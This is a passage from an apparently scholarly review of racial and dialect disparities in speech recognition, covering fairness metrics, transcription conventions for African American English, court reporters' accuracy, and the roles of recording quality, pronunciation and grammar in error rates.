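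When a system changes, the difference between two groups' error rates can grow while the ratio barely moves. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, joined Whisper's audio encoder to a language model and then removed layers of the encoder to make the system more efficient. They tested it on Fair-Speech, a dataset of voice commands recorded by 593 paid speakers in the United States and described in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Removing eight of the 32 layers raised the WER from 27.2 to 51.0 percent for Black speakers and from 13.7 to 26.5 percent for Asian speakers, who had one of the lowest rates. The difference grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio stayed close to 2. Someone who saw only the ratio might think nothing had changed for Black speakers, although the system now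 got about half their words wrong.

Kolluri and colleagues used the WER of the worst-off group as their main measure, and their experiment shows why the overall average is not enough. When they removed only the top two layers, the overall WER improved slightly, from 21.6 to 21.1 percent, but the WER for Black speakers got worse, from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Most studies of pruning report only the overall WER, which would have missed this decline.

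With more than two groups, researchers also have to decide which groups to compare. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas, including the difference between the best and worst groups' error rates, the standard deviation of the groups' error rates, and their average distance from the mean. Dividing the speakers in the 2020 audit by race and gender gives four groups, with WERs of 0.41, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.17. The three formulas put the gap at 24, 9 and 8 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also warn that a narrow gap does not prove a system is fair if it serves every group badly. A developer could close any gap by making the software worse for the people it now serves well. Doing so would not lower the WER of the worst-off group, which is a good reason to report that WER alongside the gap.

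When speakers are divided into many small groups, the group with the most errors may rank last because of a few unusual voices. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, divided the Fair-Speech participants by every recorded characteristic at once. For Whisper, the group with the most errors was a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole did much better than Black speakers.

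### Allowing for differences between speakers

A study with thousands of snippets may still have only a few dozen speakers. Two snippets from the same person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so the second adds less information than a snippet from someone new. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend averaging each speaker's results first and then averaging over speakers. They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

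n > 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ measures how much error rates vary from speaker to speaker, and the two z values correspond to the permitted risks of a false alarm and of a miss. With a gap of 10 points, a σ of 15 points and conventional levels of risk, each group needs about 35 speakers. More recordings of the same people do little to lower that number.

The main result of the 2020 audit passes this test. Koenecke and colleagues reported standard errors of 0.004 and 0.003 for the two averages. These are so small that the calculation probably treated the snippets as independent. If speakers vary as much as Herron and colleagues estimate, the gap between groups of 73 and 42 people has a standard error of about 0.03. The measured gap of 0.16 is more than five times that. The results for single sites, with 13 to 39 speakers each, are much less certain.

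Regression can allow for speakers and for other characteristics at once. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, treat the number of errors in a recording as a random count whose expected value, λ, satisfies

log λ = log N + μ_group + r_speaker + θ·x

N is the number of words, and μ is the effect of the speaker's group. r is the speaker's tendency to get more or fewer errors than the rest of the group, and x is anything else worth controlling for, such as age. The gap between two groups is the ratio of their error rates, which equals e raised to the difference between their μ values. With this method, researchers can keep recordings that have no partner, which they would have to discard if they used matching. The 2020 audit lost about half its snippets to matching.

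Liu and colleagues tested their regression method on simulated data in which the two groups had the same true error rate. With 5,000 recordings from 100 speakers in each group, and a good deal of variation between speakers, a simple comparison of WERs reported a significant gap in 43 percent of trials, when it should have done so in 5 percent. The regression reported a significant gap in 5.2 percent of trials.

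The same problem appeared in real data. LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, has two standard test sets, with 40 and 33 speakers. In a simple comparison, men had significantly fewer errors than women on one set (a male-to-female ratio of 0.86) and significantly more on the other (1.34). Neither difference was significant once the regression accounted for variation between individual speakers.

The correction can also enlarge a gap. Veliche and colleagues tested a recogniser that Meta trained on social media videos. Its WER on Fair-Speech was 4.9 percent for Black speakers and 4.03 percent for white speakers, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio estimated by regression was about 2. Veliche and colleagues do not explain the increase. It may be because the regression compares typical speakers, while a few people with very high error rates can raise a group's simple average.

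The makeup of each group also affects the measured gap. Men in Fair-Speech had about twice the WER of women on some systems, but the Black participants, who had the most errors, included more men than women. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women who were alike in every other recorded characteristic, the overall gender gap disappeared. When they matched speakers the same way to compare ethnic groups, Black speakers still had more errors.

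### Measures of meaning and of single features

None of these methods changes what counts as an error, and WER gives every word the same weight. *Semantic Distance* (2021) compared two sets of output with an identical WER of 7.44 percent. Software that picks out names of people and places scored 0.75 out of 1 on one set and 0.59 on the other.

Semantic distance, the measure proposed there, uses a language model to turn the reference and the output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how far apart the lists are. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) found that semantic distance followed users' ratings of transcripts more closely than the WER did.

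An alternative that takes less computation is the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters instead of words. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed people a reference transcript and two machine transcripts and asked which was better. When all the judges of a pair agreed, the transcript they preferred had the lower WER 75 percent of the time and the lower character error rate 86 percent of the time. The best version of semantic distance did slightly better than the character error rate, but the difference could be due to chance. The recordings were clear readings of audiobooks, and the judges agreed on only 48 percent of the pairs, so the result may not carry over to conversation in AAE. The character error rate can also weigh errors oddly. In "we had a coal day in spring", the missing "the" and its space count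 as four errors, while "coal" in place of "cold" counts as only two.

Other measures focus on the parts of a sentence that matter most for a task. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of names and key terms that the system does not transcribe exactly. It would count no error if the system transcribed "don't call Maria" as "call Maria". *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each output keeps the meaning of the reference, and reports the share that do not. This measure would count the missing "don't" as an error, but it counts a slightly wrong message and a disastrous one equally.

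Measures that rely on language models may also misjudge dialect. If a speaker says "I be in my office by 7:30" and the recogniser writes "I'm in my office by 7:30", the transcript loses the habitual meaning, and a language model that does not recognise the construction could pass it as correct. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) notes that automatic scores for other kinds of text can make the opposite mistake, marking down a sentence because it is in dialect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) describes a useful check, in which researchers score a sentence against a version in another dialect and then against a version with a different meaning. A sound measure should rate the change of meaning as worse.

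Researchers can count errors in speech sounds to find out which sounds cause trouble. In a study of Dutch, *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) looked up the reference and the output in a pronouncing dictionary and compared the two strings of sounds. This method separates small errors from large ones but ignores how the person pronounced the words. Scott and colleagues instead compared the dictionary sounds of the output with the sounds that linguists had heard on the recording. Under their measure, if someone says "tes'" and the recogniser correctly writes "test", the output counts as partly wrong because it has an extra "t", while "tess" would count as perfect. The measure can point to sounds associated with errors, but it is a poor measure of accuracy.

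The narrowest approach is to score one dialect feature at a time. In a 47-word snippet, one wrong word adds only about 0.02 to the WER, even if the recogniser gets that kind of word wrong every time. Mojarad and Tang therefore scored words such as "cold" separately from the sentences around them. Separate scores can show developers which features to work on, whereas dialect density combines all features into one number. But someone has to find and label every instance of a feature, and a result for "cold" gives no information about how the recogniser handles a missing "is".

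Careful scoring also cannot correct for inconsistent transcripts. One of Feng's co-authors had the impression that transcribers of the Dutch recordings silently corrected children's slips but wrote down those of non-native adults. If so, the same recogniser's scores for the two groups would differ partly because the transcribers had treated their slips differently.

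## Who decides the correct transcript

One of the Black speakers in the 2020 audit said "he a pastor". A verbatim transcript records the words the person said, so it reads "he a pastor". A standardised transcript puts them into the grammar of Mainstream US English, "he's a pastor". The choice of reference determines which output counts as having one wrong word in three:

| Output | WER if the reference is "he a pastor" | WER if the reference is "he's a pastor" |
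|---|---|---|
| "he a pastor" | 0 | 0.33 |
| "he's a pastor" | 0.33 | 0 |

The same choice affects training. If transcribers add "is" wherever AAE speakers leave it out, training counts the dialect form as an error, and the loss is lowest for a network that adds "is" too, even when the word is plainly not in the recording.

Under CORAAL's transcription rules, adding an "is" that the speaker didn't say counts as an error, and so does writing "tes" for "test". Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" and "dat" (for "that"), which were close to what people had said, but they did not count the cases. In their test of five open recognisers, the word error rate (WER) was 10 to 14 points higher for utterances with a null copula than for those with the verb. One added "is" raises the WER of a ten-word utterance by 10 points, so some of that gap may come from systems standardising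 the grammar. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. Standardising is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the systems also got other words in these utterances wrong more often.

### What the transcript is for

Whether changing "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor" serves the speaker depends on who will use the text. In a caption, the added verb usually does little harm, because viewers have only a second or two to read the line and most expect the standard form. But a deaf viewer may have no other way to tell how the person talks.

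The Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, which sets the rules for transcripts in US federal courts, requires court reporters to transcribe grammatical errors as spoken. Reporters normally leave out "uhms" and false starts unless doing so could change the meaning. The rules therefore treat removing hesitations and correcting grammar as separate decisions. Under *Clean Verbatim*, a transcription firm's guidance for depositions, transcribers keep a witness's hesitations but remove the lawyers', so the lawyers will seem more fluent on paper than the people they question.

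A word-for-word transcript can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the dialect. *Testifying While Black*, a blog post by Jones and Kalbfeld about their research, describes an appeal in which a judge claimed that nobody could tell the tense of "he finna shoot me", and that it might mean "he was finna shoot me". But speakers of African American English can drop "is" and not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. Writing "he's about to shoot me" would have served the speaker better with that judge than the exact words did.

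In a medical note, the meaning matters more than the wording, but a small change in grammar can change the meaning. If a patient says "I be dizzy", using the habitual "be" to mean that they are regularly dizzy, and the software writes "I'm dizzy", the note records only how the patient feels today. Hesitations can matter too, since doctors use them as signs of some neurological and speech disorders.

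A search query will usually find the same results with or without "is", because the word carries so little information. But in a collection of transcripts, a search for the exact phrase "he's a pastor" will miss a verbatim transcript that reads "he a pastor".

### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much such choices vary in practice. They took 27 CORAAL files, about ten hours of speech, and compared six transcripts of each. Four were the work of people:

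- CORAAL's own transcript
- a verbatim transcript from Rev, a transcription company
- a second verbatim transcript from Rev, for which the order gave the accent as "Other African American"
- a verbatim transcript from Amberscript, another transcription company

The other two came from Rev's own recogniser and OpenAI's Whisper.

Heuser and colleagues scored human transcripts against one another and found WERs between 10 and 20 percent. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike, and the CORAAL and Amberscript transcripts differed most. A recogniser's WER could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. A change of that size could not by itself produce the 16-point gap in the 2020 audit.

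Heuser and colleagues wrote automatic tests for three kinds of difference. The most common kind was fillers, repetitions and restarts. The second most common was grammatical features that distinguish AAE from Mainstream US English, which they checked with 17 tests. Choices between forms such as "gonna" and "going to" accounted for very few differences. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) report in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* that the three kinds together made up just under 30 percent of all differences. The rest could be mishearings, typing errors or choices the tests did not catch.

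Rev trained its recogniser on its own transcribers' work, and the recogniser's output resembled their transcripts most closely. The evidence that it reproduces their habits is clearer for hesitations than for grammar. Grammar accounted for about the same share of the differences between the recogniser's output and Rev's ordinary human transcript as it did when Heuser and colleagues compared the output with CORAAL. If the recogniser had simply copied its transcribers' grammar, the share should have been smaller.

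They suspect that both Rev's transcribers and its software tend to standardise. Rev's style guide tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but those two instructions conflict when a speaker says "he a pastor". Rev and Amberscript both call their product verbatim, but Amberscript's *Instructions for editing an audio/video file* (2020) tells transcribers to write verbatim files "exactly as it sounds", including slang such as "gunna".

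### How a recogniser picks up a style

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that recognisers learn their transcribers' habits. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained versions of a mid-sized Whisper model on sets of transcripts, varying the share that kept hesitations and repetitions from zero to 100 percent. The researchers then measured how well each model reproduced hesitations, using a score that falls when the model misses real ones or adds false ones.

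When 10 percent of the training transcripts included hesitations, the score was 2 percent. When the share was between about 15 and 85 percent, the models were inconsistent, writing some hesitations and omitting others. Wagner and colleagues also trained models on examples marked with their transcript style. When they used the marker to request hesitations, the score stayed at about 80 percent for every mixture, including the 10 percent one.

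The model without markers was in the same position as the invented recogniser that always wrote "coal". The result with markers shows that ten percent was enough for the model to learn from, but without markers the majority of the transcripts determined what it wrote. The experiment did not test dialect grammar, but the same thing could happen if one transcriber in ten wrote "he a pastor" and the other nine wrote "he's a pastor".

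### When the transcriber misunderstands

A transcriber can choose between a verbatim and a standardised version only after understanding the sentence. In the journal article that the blog post describes, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested this understanding in 27 court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences that people had actually said, such as "When you tryna go to the store?" and "Don't nobody never say nothing to them." The sentences covered 13 features of the dialect. The reporters heard a mix of voices, with each sentence played twice and followed by ten seconds of silence. They transcribed each sentence and paraphrased it in "classroom English".

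To be certified, court reporters must transcribe with 95 or 98 percent accuracy, depending on the certifying organisation. In Texas, even 94.8 percent is a fail, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026). The reporters in Philadelphia got an average of 82.9 percent of the words and 59.5 percent of the sentences right. Accurso reports in *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony* that word accuracy ranged from 58.4 to 91.2 percent, so even the best reporter fell short of the standard. In 701 of the 2,241 transcriptions, or 31 percent, the mistakes changed details such as who did something, when or where. Only 33 percent of the paraphrases were correct.

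One reporter heard "He a delivery man" and wrote "he's Larry, man". Another transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood", which means he isn't usually there, as "We going to be in this neighborhood". Black reporters transcribed no more accurately than the others, but they paraphrased better.

The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019) reproduces a letter of objection from two court reporters' associations. The associations pointed out that a reporter in court can interrupt a witness or ask for an interpreter, and that paraphrasing is not part of the job. Testimony also gives a reporter more context than a single sentence does, and the certification test uses different material, so the experiment does not show how often court records are wrong.

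On the other hand, the reporters told Jones and Kalbfeld that the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court. Courts officially encourage reporters to ask questions but strongly discourage it in practice. A reporter who is sure the witness said "he's Larry, man" also has no reason to ask.

If a developer trained and tested a recogniser on transcripts with mistakes like these, the output "he's Larry, man" would lower the loss and count as correct. The system could reach a WER of zero and still misreport the speaker. Court reporters in an experiment are not producing training data, and people who transcribe recordings can replay them. But WER does not count mistakes that the output shares with the reference. This matters more as AI companies move into court reporting, as Verbit.AI already has with its courtroom transcription.

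### What normalisation hides

Before scoring, researchers put the reference and the output into a common form, a step called normalisation, so that a system doesn't lose points for writing "7" where the reference has "seven". In the 2020 audit, Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells the word the way some AAE speakers pronounce it. They changed "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to", and removed expletives and fillers such as "um". They also deleted the marks showing where human transcribers could not make out the words. These marks appeared in 16 percent of the Black speakers' snippets and 11 percent of the white speakers'. Leaving out snippets with questionable content barely changed the results.

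These rules make the comparison fairer, since the two groups' transcripts came from different projects, but they also hide differences that users may care about. In "When you tryna go to the store?", "tryna" means "intend to". A system that writes "trying to" gets full marks even though this slightly changes the question, and a system that censors a speaker's swearing isn't penalized either. But none of the rules supplies a missing "is", so if a speaker says "he a pastor", writing "he's a pastor" still counts as an error.

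Many researchers now use the normalisation code that OpenAI released with Whisper. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), so does the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers. The code expands contractions, so "he's a pastor" becomes "he is a pastor". If the verbatim reference is "he a pastor" and the recogniser outputs "he's a pastor", the added "is" still counts as one error in three words. If the reference is standardised to "he's a pastor", the code expands it to four words, which lowers the WER for the output "he a pastor" from 0.33 to 0.25.

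Normalisation removes only some of the effect of style. McNamara and colleagues had two human transcripts of 16 hours of podcasts, one verbatim and one that Rev's transcribers had lightly edited for readability. They scored OpenAI's recogniser and two settings of Rev's recogniser against each transcript, then scored them again, accepting either version wherever the transcripts differed.

| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, edited reference | WER, either accepted |
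|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 8.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Rev, non-verbatim setting | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

Rev's verbatim setting beats OpenAI's system by about 3 points on one reference and loses by about the same amount on the other. When either version is acceptable, the three score almost the same. Using rules to remove fillers, stutters and repetitions, and applying Whisper's normalisation, only lowered OpenAI's error rate from 11.2 to 9.2 percent. McNamara and colleagues work for Rev and acknowledge that using the company's transcribers may slightly favour its software, but this bias does not explain why the ranking reverses.

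If a test accepts both "he a pastor" and "he's a pastor" as correct, a system that rewrites every null copula gets a perfect score, and the test no longer shows that the system changes what dialect speakers say. Researchers can avoid this by recording which version each output matches.

### Readable text or the speaker's own words

Standardised text is easier for many people to read and for other software to process. *Reverb* (2024), which describes Rev's open speech recogniser, reports that caption readers preferred a style halfway between verbatim and edited. That preference concerned hesitations and stutters, so it is weak evidence about whether the same readers would want "he a pastor" changed.

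Some speakers may want their words standardised. Heuser and colleagues suggest that a person in an interview or a trial might prefer "going to" to "gonna", although they did not ask any speakers. Prejudice is a practical reason to want this. Many of the Philadelphia reporters assumed that the people on the recordings were criminals because of how they sounded, and readers of a verbatim transcript could assume the same about a witness.

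One reason to transcribe speech verbatim is respect, since a transcriber who "cleans up" a dialect treats it as a mistake. Standardising also loses information, because nobody can tell from "he's a pastor" whether the speaker said the verb, while someone who knows AAE can turn "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor" at any time. It also gives the transcriber another chance to get the meaning wrong, as with "I be dizzy". It therefore makes sense to keep a verbatim transcript and produce a standardised one from it when a reader or speaker wants one.

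Heuser and colleagues propose that customers should be able to choose whether a transcript keeps the grammar of their dialect. The technology for this partly exists. *Reverb* has a setting that runs from zero for edited text to one for verbatim, and the markers that Wagner and colleagues used let one model write in either style. Both were designed for hesitations and repetitions. To offer the same control over grammar like "he a pastor", developers would need recordings of AAE transcribed in both styles by people who understand the dialect.

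## What causes the gap: pronunciation, grammar, region or recording quality

Koenecke and colleagues inferred from their 2020 audit, without seeing any training data, that companies had trained their recognisers on too little speech from Black Americans. But the recognisers could also make more errors on speakers of African American English because the interviewers who recorded them had worse equipment.

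### Tape recorders and microphones

All the Black speakers in the audit came from CORAAL, which combines interviews by several research teams over five decades. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) pointed out that these teams recorded people in different ways. Interviewers in Princeville, and in Washington in the late 1960s, used tape. The team on the Lower East Side of New York had digital recorders but did not give the interviewee a separate microphone. The other teams used professional digital equipment.

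Princeville also has the most distinctive language in the collection. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on each site's transcripts and measured how well each model predicted the letters in the other sites' transcripts. The table gives the average perplexity for each site, which is higher when text is harder to predict. It also gives the WER of a large version of Whisper on whole interviews, including the interviewers' questions.

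| Site | Recording | WER | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Tape | 33.2% | 10.7 |
| Lower East Side | Digital, no separate microphone | 26.6% | 7.0 |
| Washington, 1968–69 | Tape | 22.1% | 8.1 |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.1% | 8.5 |
| Washington, 2015–17 | Digital | 19.8% | 8.2 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19.1% | 9.1 |
| Rochester | Digital | 13.7% | 7.5 |

Dialect and recording quality therefore vary together from site to site, so comparing sites cannot show which of them causes the errors. Some rows suggest that recording quality matters a great deal. The Lower East Side has the most predictable text but the second-highest error rate, while Valdosta has the second least predictable text and one of the lowest error rates. But the error rate for the Washington tapes is only about 2 points higher than for digital recordings made in the same city half a century later,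 so tape alone is unlikely to explain Princeville's error rate. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of dialect here, because CORAAL's transcribers wrote most pronunciations in standard spelling.

The documentary film *This Side of the River* allows a closer comparison, because its makers interviewed Princeville residents much as the linguists had, but with professional equipment. When Li and colleagues gave Whisper single utterances instead of whole interviews, its WER was 56 percent on the Princeville tapes, 29 percent on 316 utterances from the film, and 25 to 27 percent on the two Georgia sites. If equipment explained the whole difference between the tapes and the film, it would account for about nine-tenths of the difference between Princeville and Georgia. That is probably too much, since people may speak more carefully on camera and film editors tend to cut passages that are hard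 to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for speaking style.

Recording quality can explain part of Princeville's high error rate, so it may also explain part of the audit's racial gap and part of why sites with denser dialect had more errors. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so it is unknown how much of the racial gap would remain if the recordings were equally good. The quality of CORAAL's recordings cannot explain gaps in other collections, such as Fair-Speech, although those may have their own differences in equipment.

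The audit's identical-phrase test does not resolve this objection. It traced the gap to the sound, but the phrases came from the same interviews as the rest of the audit, and a poor recording also changes the sound.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper, training the finished model further on half of the CORAAL utterances. Its average WER on other CORAAL utterances fell from 34 to 27 percent, but its WER on the film rose from 29 to 82 percent, which suggests that it had not learned to handle AAE better in general. Li and colleagues had not expected the rise and do not explain it. They had divided the corpus by utterance, so the model may have trained on the same voices and transcription habits that appeared in the CORAAL test. They had also kept the encoder fixed, so only the part of the network that writes the text could change.

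### Speakers from one region

Scott and colleagues avoided the differences between CORAAL's sites by using the Pacific Northwest English corpus, which has consistently good recordings. They chose 16 long-term residents of Washington State, two men and two women from each of four groups: Black, white, ChicanX (the corpus's term for Mexican Americans) and Yakama, a Native American people. Everyone read words from the same list in the sentence "write ___ today". In 2022, Scott and colleagues ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial systems.

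| Group | WER, Amazon | WER, Apple | WER, Google | WER, IBM | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Black | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

On average, the systems made the fewest errors on white speakers, even though region, words and recording conditions were the same for everyone. The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 points on Apple's and Google's systems, 2 on Amazon's and zero on IBM's. But each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice can change a result considerably. Herron and colleagues' formula requires about 35 speakers in each group for a gap of 10 points.

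To find out which sounds caused trouble, linguists had marked 11 features of pronunciation in the recordings. Ten were:

- saying "pin" and "pen" alike
- saying "time" with a single long vowel
- dropping the "r" of "car"
- saying "this" as "dis"
- saying "with" as "wif"
- saying "test" as "tes'"
- saying "had" as "hat"
- weakening or dropping the "d" of "side"
- saying "fool" and "full" alike
- saying "feel" and "fill" alike

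The other was pronouncing "cot" and "caught" with different vowels, which many people in the western United States no longer do. Scott and colleagues report how often errors coincided with three of these features. The table sums their counts across the four systems.

| Group | "Cot" and "caught" kept apart | "Pin" and "pen" alike | Reduced consonant cluster | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6,305 |
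| White | 9 | 5 | 12 | 4,951 |
| ChicanX | 22 | 0 | 10 | 10,050 |
| Yakama | 0 | 8 | 31 | 9,530 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that the two vowel features drive the extra errors, most clearly for Black speakers. On Google's system, for example, Black speakers had errors in 5.2 percent of the places where the "cot" and "caught" distinction could occur, compared with 1.1 percent for white speakers. But on Apple's system the figures were 5.8 and 5.2 percent. White speakers kept the two vowels apart almost as often as Black speakers, and Yakama speakers never did but still had more errors than white speakers. Together, the three features coincide with 133 of 30,836 errors, or less than half a percent. Mojarad and Tang cite an earlier study of the same four ethnic dialects that attributed up to 20 percent of errors to such features.

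Scott and colleagues also argue that pronunciation matters more than grammar. Their recordings can't show whether this is true, because everyone read the same sentence and had no chance to vary the grammar, for example by leaving out "is".

Pronunciation also causes errors for Appalachian speakers, whose dialect many Americans look down on. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading the same two passages aloud. A recogniser called DARLA got more of the Tennessee speakers' vowels wrong, and 50.2 percent of the errors on their speech fitted the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in how Southerners pronounce their vowels. An earlier study of the region, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), found a WER of 59.5 percent for speakers of Southern English and 47.2 percent for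 speakers of Midland English, the variety to its north. Speech rhythm did not reliably predict the errors.

The kind of mistake a system makes is weaker evidence about the cause. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) studied 13 men with non-standard British accents. Most of the wrong words sounded like what the men had said, and most changed the meaning. This suggests that the system had trouble with the sounds, but the study included no speakers with standard accents, and the system might make the same kind of mistake with them.

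### Missing verbs and missing consonants

When they aren't reading from a word list, speakers of AAE differ from speakers of Mainstream US English in grammar as well as pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang compared one feature of each kind, the null copula and consonant cluster reduction, in 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers. Of these, 4,891 had a word ending in a consonant cluster, such as "cold", but nowhere that "is" or "are" could occur, 2,706 had a place for the verb but no such word, and 2,439 had both. They could therefore measure each feature alone before testing the two together.

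They ran the utterances through five systems that anyone can download. Two came from Kaldi, a toolkit for building older-style speech recognisers, two were versions of wav2vec 2.0, and the fifth was the smallest English-only version of Whisper.

| System | Transcribed training audio (hours) | Overall WER | Extra WER, null copula (points) | Extra WER, reduced cluster (points) | Odds ratio for the word itself |
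|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, less data | 250 | 56.4% | 9.7 | 0.8 | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, more data | 2,500 | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.3 | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 960 | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.7 | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 | 42.1% | 13.0 | 2.9 | 1.56 |
| Whisper tiny | 680,000 | 28.5% | 11.7 | 0.5 | 1.23 |

The null copula raised the error rate of the whole utterance in every system, while a reduced cluster mainly hurt transcription of the word that contained it. A reduced cluster had a small effect on the whole utterance, which Mojarad and Tang could distinguish from chance only for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model. The last column compares the odds of a correct transcription for words with full clusters to the odds for words with reduced clusters. With an odds ratio of 2.16, a system that got half of the words with reduced clusters right would get about 68 percent of the words with full clusters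 right.

The true effect of cluster reduction may be larger than measured. Software labelled each cluster as full or reduced, and human annotators often disagreed with it and with each other. Random labelling mistakes would make words with full and reduced clusters look more alike than they are. Reduced clusters are also much more common in AAE than missing verbs, so they could cause more errors in total even if each one has a smaller effect. The study can't determine this because it left out utterances with neither feature.

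Mojarad and Tang mainly wanted to know whether the two features together raise errors by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a missing verb adds 5 points to the WER and a reduced cluster adds 2. If the effects add up, an utterance with both should have a WER about 7 points higher than one with neither. If they compound, the increase should be larger, perhaps because a mistake on one word removes context the system needs for the next. No system showed compounding for the utterance as a whole, but the estimates are imprecise and allow for a combined effect up to 8 points smaller or 4 points larger than the sum.

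The results for single words were similar. Words with consonant clusters were less likely to be transcribed correctly if the utterance also had a null copula, but reducing the cluster did about the same additional harm either way. One of 30 tests suggested compounding, in the larger wav2vec 2.0 model for sentences like "they walking too fast", but chance alone would produce one or two such results.

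Differences between recording sites may affect the largest result, the penalty for a null copula. Mojarad and Tang's examples with and without the verb came from different mixtures of sites, and their analysis does not adjust for site. It does allow for differences between individual speakers, which should remove some but not all of the problem.

The larger systems made fewer errors overall but did not consistently handle either feature better. Ten times as much training audio lowered Kaldi's overall WER by 1.1 points, and a network more than three times as large lowered wav2vec 2.0's by 5.8 points. In both comparisons, the measured penalty for a null copula was higher in the larger system, although Mojarad and Tang did not test whether the increase could be due to chance. If the systems made extra errors on AAE only because it was rare in the training data, ten times as much audio with a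 similar mix of speakers should have reduced the penalty. The Kaldi result looks more like the case in which a majority outvotes a minority. But the audio came from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, and even 2,500 hours may contain too little AAE to learn from.

An earlier study, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025), avoided differences between sites by using only the 1968–69 interviews from Washington. It found that reduced consonant clusters raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 by 2.6 points, and "-in'" for "-ing" raised it by 4 points. With a language model added, each pronunciation still raised the WER by about 3 points, but errors on the words being studied fell from 12,734 to 8,283. That suggests more AAE text could prevent many errors even without new recordings. However, the researchers had trained the language model on transcripts of the same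 interviews, so it did better in this test than it would on new speech.

Some evidence suggests that recognisers detect a reduced consonant even when they transcribe the word wrongly. In a third study, *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the two encoders' internal numbers for words ending in "nt" or "nd". The classifier was trained only on words in which the speaker had dropped the last consonant, yet it could tell full "nt" and "nd" endings apart about 94 percent of the time. This suggests that the encoders keep traces of the missing sound. If so, some errors may arise later, when the system chooses what to write. The test used new speakers but did not exclude words from the training data, so the classifier may partly have recognised common words such as "and".

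### Habitual "be"

Habitual "be" is a better test of grammar because it sounds the same as any other "be". *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) tested Google's commercial system and Mozilla's open DeepSpeech on 376 habitual examples from CORAAL, such as "I be in my office by 7:30", and 2,974 examples of other uses, such as "they might be in the house". A transcript counted as correct only if it kept the grammatical role of "be", so "I'll be in my office" was wrong for a habitual sentence.

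Google's system got 72 percent of the ordinary examples right and 33 percent of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech got 39 and 8 percent. The difference remained when Martin and Tang controlled for the speed of speech, background noise, the number of surrounding words, errors on those words, and differences between speakers. Speakers who use habitual "be" may also pronounce other words differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. More likely, the systems had learned to predict "I'll be" and "might be", and rarely or never "I be".

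Errors were also more common on the neighbouring words. For Google's system, the word error rate for the words before "be" was 0.55 in habitual sentences and 0.37 in others. Most of this difference was associated with errors on "be" itself. After the controls, habitual "be" had a much smaller effect on its neighbours, and for Google that effect disappeared when the system was given the speaker's whole turn.

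Measured background noise had no consistent effect on errors. This is some evidence against recording quality as the main cause of errors in CORAAL, but a noise estimate would miss some faults of an old tape or a distant microphone.

### Dutch and Mandarin

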